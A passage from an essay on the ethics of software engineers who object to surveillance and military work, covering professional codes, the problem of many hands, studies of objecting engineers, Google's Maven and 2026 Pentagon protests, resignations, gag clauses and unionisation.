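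The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a shorter code. Its members agree "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public" and to "protect the privacy of others".

Neither society's code makes an exception for work that someone else would otherwise do. But both leave the hardest judgement to the engineer. Someone who builds licence-plate cameras may sincerely believe that they make the public safer and that this justifies the loss of privacy. A critic can use the same clauses that support this view to argue against the cameras.

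ACM disciplined or expelled some members under its previous code of ethics, but "it didn't happen a lot", says Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision, in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). ACM prefers to talk to people about their decisions. An expelled member can keep writing software, whereas a doctor who loses their licence has to stop practising. If surveillance work required a licence too, an employer would find it harder to replace an engineer who refused on ethical grounds, because every qualified replacement would have to follow the same code.

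Reading the code may not change what people do either. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers short stories about ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. Those told to consider the code gave much the same answers as the rest. A study of 168 people could miss a small effect, and it's easier to be ethical in a story than in a job. The experiment also tested only whether the code changes people's minds. Someone who has already decided to object might still find it useful to show their manager a clause from the code.

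### The problem of many hands

Kashmir Hill found that the people who developed face recognition had each expected someone else to deal with its social consequences. This is an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase about government officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

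Nissenbaum's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Programmers had made mistakes, designers had left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Nissenbaum warns against concluding that, because no one person caused the accidents, nobody is accountable. She recommends clear standards of care for software, and strict liability for software sold to the public, under which the producer must pay for harm even if nobody can prove negligence. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to have someone inside it look for problems.

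Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart give a more exact definition in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). The problem arises when a group is responsible for a harm but none of its members is. On their account, a person deserves blame for a harm only if they were capable of moral choice, helped cause the harm, did something wrong, knew or should have known what would happen, and were free to act differently.

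Suppose a police force uses a company's software to track peaceful protesters. One engineer wrote the part that imports records and didn't know who the customer was. Another built the search page and knew the customer, but would have had to leave the country if she lost her job. A third warned a manager, who assumed the legal department would deal with it. Each has at least a partial excuse, but the company as a whole had the information and freedom it needed to stop.

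Van de Poel and his co-authors separate blame for past harm from responsibility for preventing future harm. A company can assign responsibility for prevention in advance. For example, it can give a named engineer the job of checking how customers use the software and the power to suspend an account, and that engineer could then no longer plead ignorance.

Being replaceable doesn't give an engineer any of these excuses. Someone the company could replace within a week may still know what the software is for, be free to refuse, and write the code that finds the protesters.

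### Choosing what to work on

Researchers usually have more freedom than engineers to choose their projects. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Phillip Rogaway told his fellow cryptographers that they had used this freedom badly. Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American mass surveillance two years earlier, and Rogaway thought his field had done little about it. "Cryptography rearranges power," he wrote, so cryptographers can't treat their work as politically neutral. He urged them to work on tools that protect ordinary people from surveillance and to think carefully before accepting military money.

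Rogaway also criticised some work meant to protect privacy, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to a database's answers so that people who query it learn almost nothing about any individual. This technique usually assumes that the database's owner is trustworthy, but the owner may be the main threat. An engineer who adds such a safeguard to a police database may therefore make it more acceptable without protecting anyone from the police.

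Replaceability strengthens Rogaway's advice about what to work on. If many cryptographers want military grants, turning one down may change very little. Far fewer people build tools against mass surveillance, so someone who does may produce something that would not otherwise exist.

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), the human-computer interaction researchers Eric Baumer and Six Silberman suggest three questions to help designers decide whether to build anything at all. Would a less technical approach work as well? Would the technology do more harm than the problem it addresses? Does it solve the real problem, or only a version that a computer can handle? An employer who wants better work, for instance, may end up with software that counts the minutes people spend away from their desks. An engineer can raise these questions most easily at the start, before the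 company has spent money or promised a customer anything.

### What happened to engineers who objected

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people, who had been writing software for 17 years on average, and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether respondents had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what they did about it. Seventeen described concerns about military work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance of workers or citizens. People who had had such concerns were probably more likely to respond, so the study can't show how common they are.

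Engineers did best when they asked for small changes that suited the company. One found a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes, and the company investigated thoroughly because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. Another, who had to build an app that would track workers' locations at all times, proposed turning the tracking off whenever they left the site. His boss shared the concern but said the change was too much work.

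Objections to a company's whole business rarely changed anything. An engineer at a payday lender never raised his, because he expected the founders to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

Some engineers got further by not mentioning ethics. A researcher who feared that a face recognition project would lead to surveillance told managers that his team was too small to identify people in photographs. He persuaded them to build an easier tool that checked whether two photographs showed the same person. By contrast, someone who worked on a job-matching service quoted the organisation's code of ethics when asking managers to invest in more checks or slow down. The same person recalled that after they raised an ethical concern, a director warned them that the aid sector was small and their career in it was pretty much over.

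The interviews and survey answers also show that some engineers are much easier to replace than others. One contractor who turned down a job said the company hired someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept and do the work badly. Another interviewee had been the only competent software developer on a project, and doubted that the firm ever finished it. A third heard that a client had cancelled a project after he resigned. Engineers may therefore have more influence over small projects that are already in trouble than over a large company's main product.

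Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics courses and checklists mostly help engineers notice problems, but the engineers they studied had noticed the problems and lacked the power to fix them.

### Two protests at Google

Google employees have more power than most workers, and their best-known success came in 2018. Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon project to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would let the contract lapse.

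Because Palantir took over the work, the protest changed Google more than the Pentagon. Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, and in October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles.

In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon anyway and told staff in a memo quoted by Nolan that it "proudly" works with the military.

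The second protest was much smaller. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 in 2026, so roughly one in 20 signed the first letter and one in 300 the second. Employees in 2018 had several months to campaign against a contract they knew about, whereas in 2026 Google negotiated in secret, and news that it had signed came out at almost the same time as the letter. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, but that many staff still hadn't heard of the deal.

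Google had also made protest harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024 it fired 50 people who had protested against a contract with Israel, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Google also had more to lose by refusing than in 2018, when an executive reportedly told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, and several of Google's competitors had signed.

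But the Maven protest still mattered eight years later. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after an employee protest. They also noticed that Google researchers had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and some in the administration feared that the company might back out again. A protest can make a firm less attractive as a supplier for years afterward. The effect here was modest, since the Pentagon signed with Google a few weeks later.

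### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought another petition would fail. He thought Google would not care much if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought ten of them, or even one, might be enough. He pinned his hopes on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-led work on its Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and had publicly criticised mass surveillance.

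An example with invented numbers shows why Turner could be right. If replacing an ordinary engineer costs $300,000, replacing 100 costs $30 million, much less than a contract worth up to $200 million. But if one leading scientist's resignation delays the company's main AI model by a month, at a cost of $500 million, the company loses more than the contract is worth.

A larger group of senior people would be harder to hold together, because the company could offer some of them large bonuses to stay. If a plan needs all ten members to stand firm and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, it succeeds only 11% of the time.

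Turner collected signatures from about 250 colleagues on a petition asking Dean to act, and encouraged Dean to sign the brief supporting Anthropic, which he did. Turner also used his holidays to write 25 pages of proposed contract limits and oversight rules. They would have ruled out bulk profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body chosen by the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Google could have overruled the body, but would have had to disclose each time it did so to its AI staff in a yearly report.

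Turner had lunch with Dean in March and then sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says that junior staff reviewed it but that he never heard back from the senior staff. Google signed a few weeks later, and he left on 9 June without another job.

Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but he doesn't know this. Dean left Google in August, and nothing public connects his departure to the deal. As far as anyone outside Google knows, nobody has tested whether a threat to resign from someone so hard to replace would have worked. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied it anyway. He had hoped that a refusal by Google, added to Anthropic's, would encourage other companies to refuse. He now thinks society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually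 laws, because people with strong principles don't reliably act on them.

### The resignations and the gag clause

René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, also resigned over the Pentagon deal. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported his departure in June. Two DeepMind researchers followed in October.

One was Andreas Kirsch, who told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified military settings. He said Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its models and to have no power to veto those uses. His remarks appear in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under a consistent process, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation.

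The other was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on making electricity grids more efficient. She objected to both the Pentagon agreement and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel that Google says is not aimed at sensitive military work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she first tried to change things from inside. She wrote to her team and asked to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and some were removed for breaking rules on "aggressive language". According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the Pentagon deal became public. She formally resigned on 20 October.

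Liguori's contract banned her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke to reporters anyway. She had been prepared to lose her job, but was much more frightened of being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies. British law cancels contract terms that stop workers from reporting crimes or dangers to health in the public interest, but it may not protect someone who thinks a lawful contract is immoral.

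In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. The company also planned to ease the terms for new recruits, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Liguori's resignation did not stop either contract, but by speaking out she probably made it easier for the next person to do the same.

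### What each option costs

| | Main cost | Who can best afford it | How replaceability matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying to influence | Continuing to contribute to the work | Senior staff with a say in decisions | A worse successor is a reason to stay, but a replaceable person has little bargaining power |
| Objecting openly | Lost promotion, dismissal or a lawsuit | People with savings or a strong reputation | The firm can replace the critic but can't take back what the public has learned |
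| Refusing a task | A bad review or dismissal | Senior staff at firms with many projects | A colleague often does the task instead |
| Leaving | Salary, shares and perhaps a visa | People without dependants or immigration worries | The work slows only until a successor is ready |
| Organising | Time and the risk of retaliation | Permanent staff with legal protection | A group is much harder to replace than one person |

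Money and immigration status affect all five. People in Widder and colleagues' study found it easier to act if they had savings, few debts or parents who could help. One could do without his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father died. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Two engineers with the same skills and convictions may therefore face very different consequences.

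What engineers owe and can change also depends on the job market. One interviewee argued in 2022 that developers had a special duty to be "sticks in the mud about ethics" because they could always find work, even after the 2008 financial crisis. Laura Nolan thinks workers have since lost influence because of layoffs and because companies hope AI will replace engineers. Lovely thinks leading AI researchers are close to the peak of their power, since companies depend on them now but may not once AI can do the research. Both can be right, because a company that depends on a few highly paid researchers may still be glad to lose some of its other engineers.

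Open objection does the most good when the engineer knows something the public doesn't, because people will still know the software exists even if a replacement finishes it. An engineer who repeats a known complaint takes a similar risk and adds less. Raising concerns was also hard on people in Widder and colleagues' study, several of whom described anxiety or depression. One was so distressed by what his employer wanted that he threw up in the car park before work.

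Refusing a task usually requires less sacrifice than resigning, especially at a large company. An engineer who got a transfer said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." Refusal can have more effect when the engineer is an expert on the risk. Someone who worked on hospital software refused to rush out an update that could endanger patients and told a manager to discipline or fire him. The manager backed down. Other engineers pretended to do the work or deliberately did it badly, which lowers the risk of punishment but involves the daily deception that worried Jonathan Glover.

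An engineer who quits stops contributing immediately, but the employer may carry on as planned. Alex Karp acknowledged that some of his favourite employees had left Palantir over its work for ICE, and the contract continued. Former employees can speak more freely, unless a gag clause prevents it, and can take their skills to a project they believe in. But people who have spent years in military or surveillance work may get most of their job offers from the same industry.

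### Organising so that refusal is harder to punish

Hardly any participants in Widder and colleagues' study mentioned unions, and one who had tried to organise had done so alone. DeepMind's British staff went further in May 2026, when 98% of the union members who voted backed a bid for recognition that would cover about 1,000 staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google pointed out that this was not a vote of the whole workforce. The workers wanted Google to restore its old limits on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

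A right to refuse would help people who can't afford to lose their jobs. One respondent to Widder and colleagues' survey had worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military projects. A company could still give the work to someone willing, but if half of a specialist team refuses, it may have to delay the project, pay more or hire people who know less about the system.

The DeepMind organisers also considered "research strikes", in which staff would keep making minor updates but hold back work that could significantly improve Gemini. If enough researchers took part, Google could not easily replace them. Google might not notice the strike at first, which would protect the strikers but make the strike harder to negotiate with, because managers have to know what would end it.

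New rules on workplace access may help unions recruit. Another British union, Prospect, won the right to speak to Google's UK staff days after the rules took effect, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. A larger union could negotiate without relying on someone as hard to replace as Dean. Its members might disagree about military work, though, because many engineers want better pay or job security and don't object to selling to the Pentagon.

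### The engineer who stays

Engineers who have doubts about a surveillance company can have sound reasons to stay, even if staying can look like an excuse for keeping a good salary. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about an organisation's faults leave, it loses those most likely to complain. If every engineer with doubts leaves, nobody may be left to question the company's next feature or warn the public about it.

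People who stay sometimes succeed in changing the work. The researcher who steered his team away from identifying faces could not have done so after resigning. Google reportedly stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract in 2026 after an ethics review, so its internal checks can block some projects. Engineers also have a weaker duty to leave if they contribute very little to the work they oppose. Someone who improves electricity grids at DeepMind, for example, is much further from military surveillance than someone who adapts Gemini for classified networks.

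An engineer who stays to have influence still has to watch for self-deception. Salary, friends and interesting work make it tempting to believe that the next attempt to influence the company will go better. One person in Widder and colleagues' study said that rising to a position of power would mean compromising one's ideals "quite heavily".

An engineer can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would count as failure. For example, they could resolve to leave if the company starts selling searches of purchased location data, or if it hasn't let an outside auditor check its logs by a certain date. Telling a trusted colleague makes the promise harder to forget, and it's easier to keep with some savings to live on after quitting.

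An engineer who says both "someone else would do my job" and "I can do more good from inside" has the same difficulty as a firm that claims to be replaceable but safer than its rivals. They should be able to name something they have changed, such as a feature the company dropped or a shorter limit on how long it keeps data. An engineer who has been there for years and can't think of an example has good reason to doubt that staying helps.
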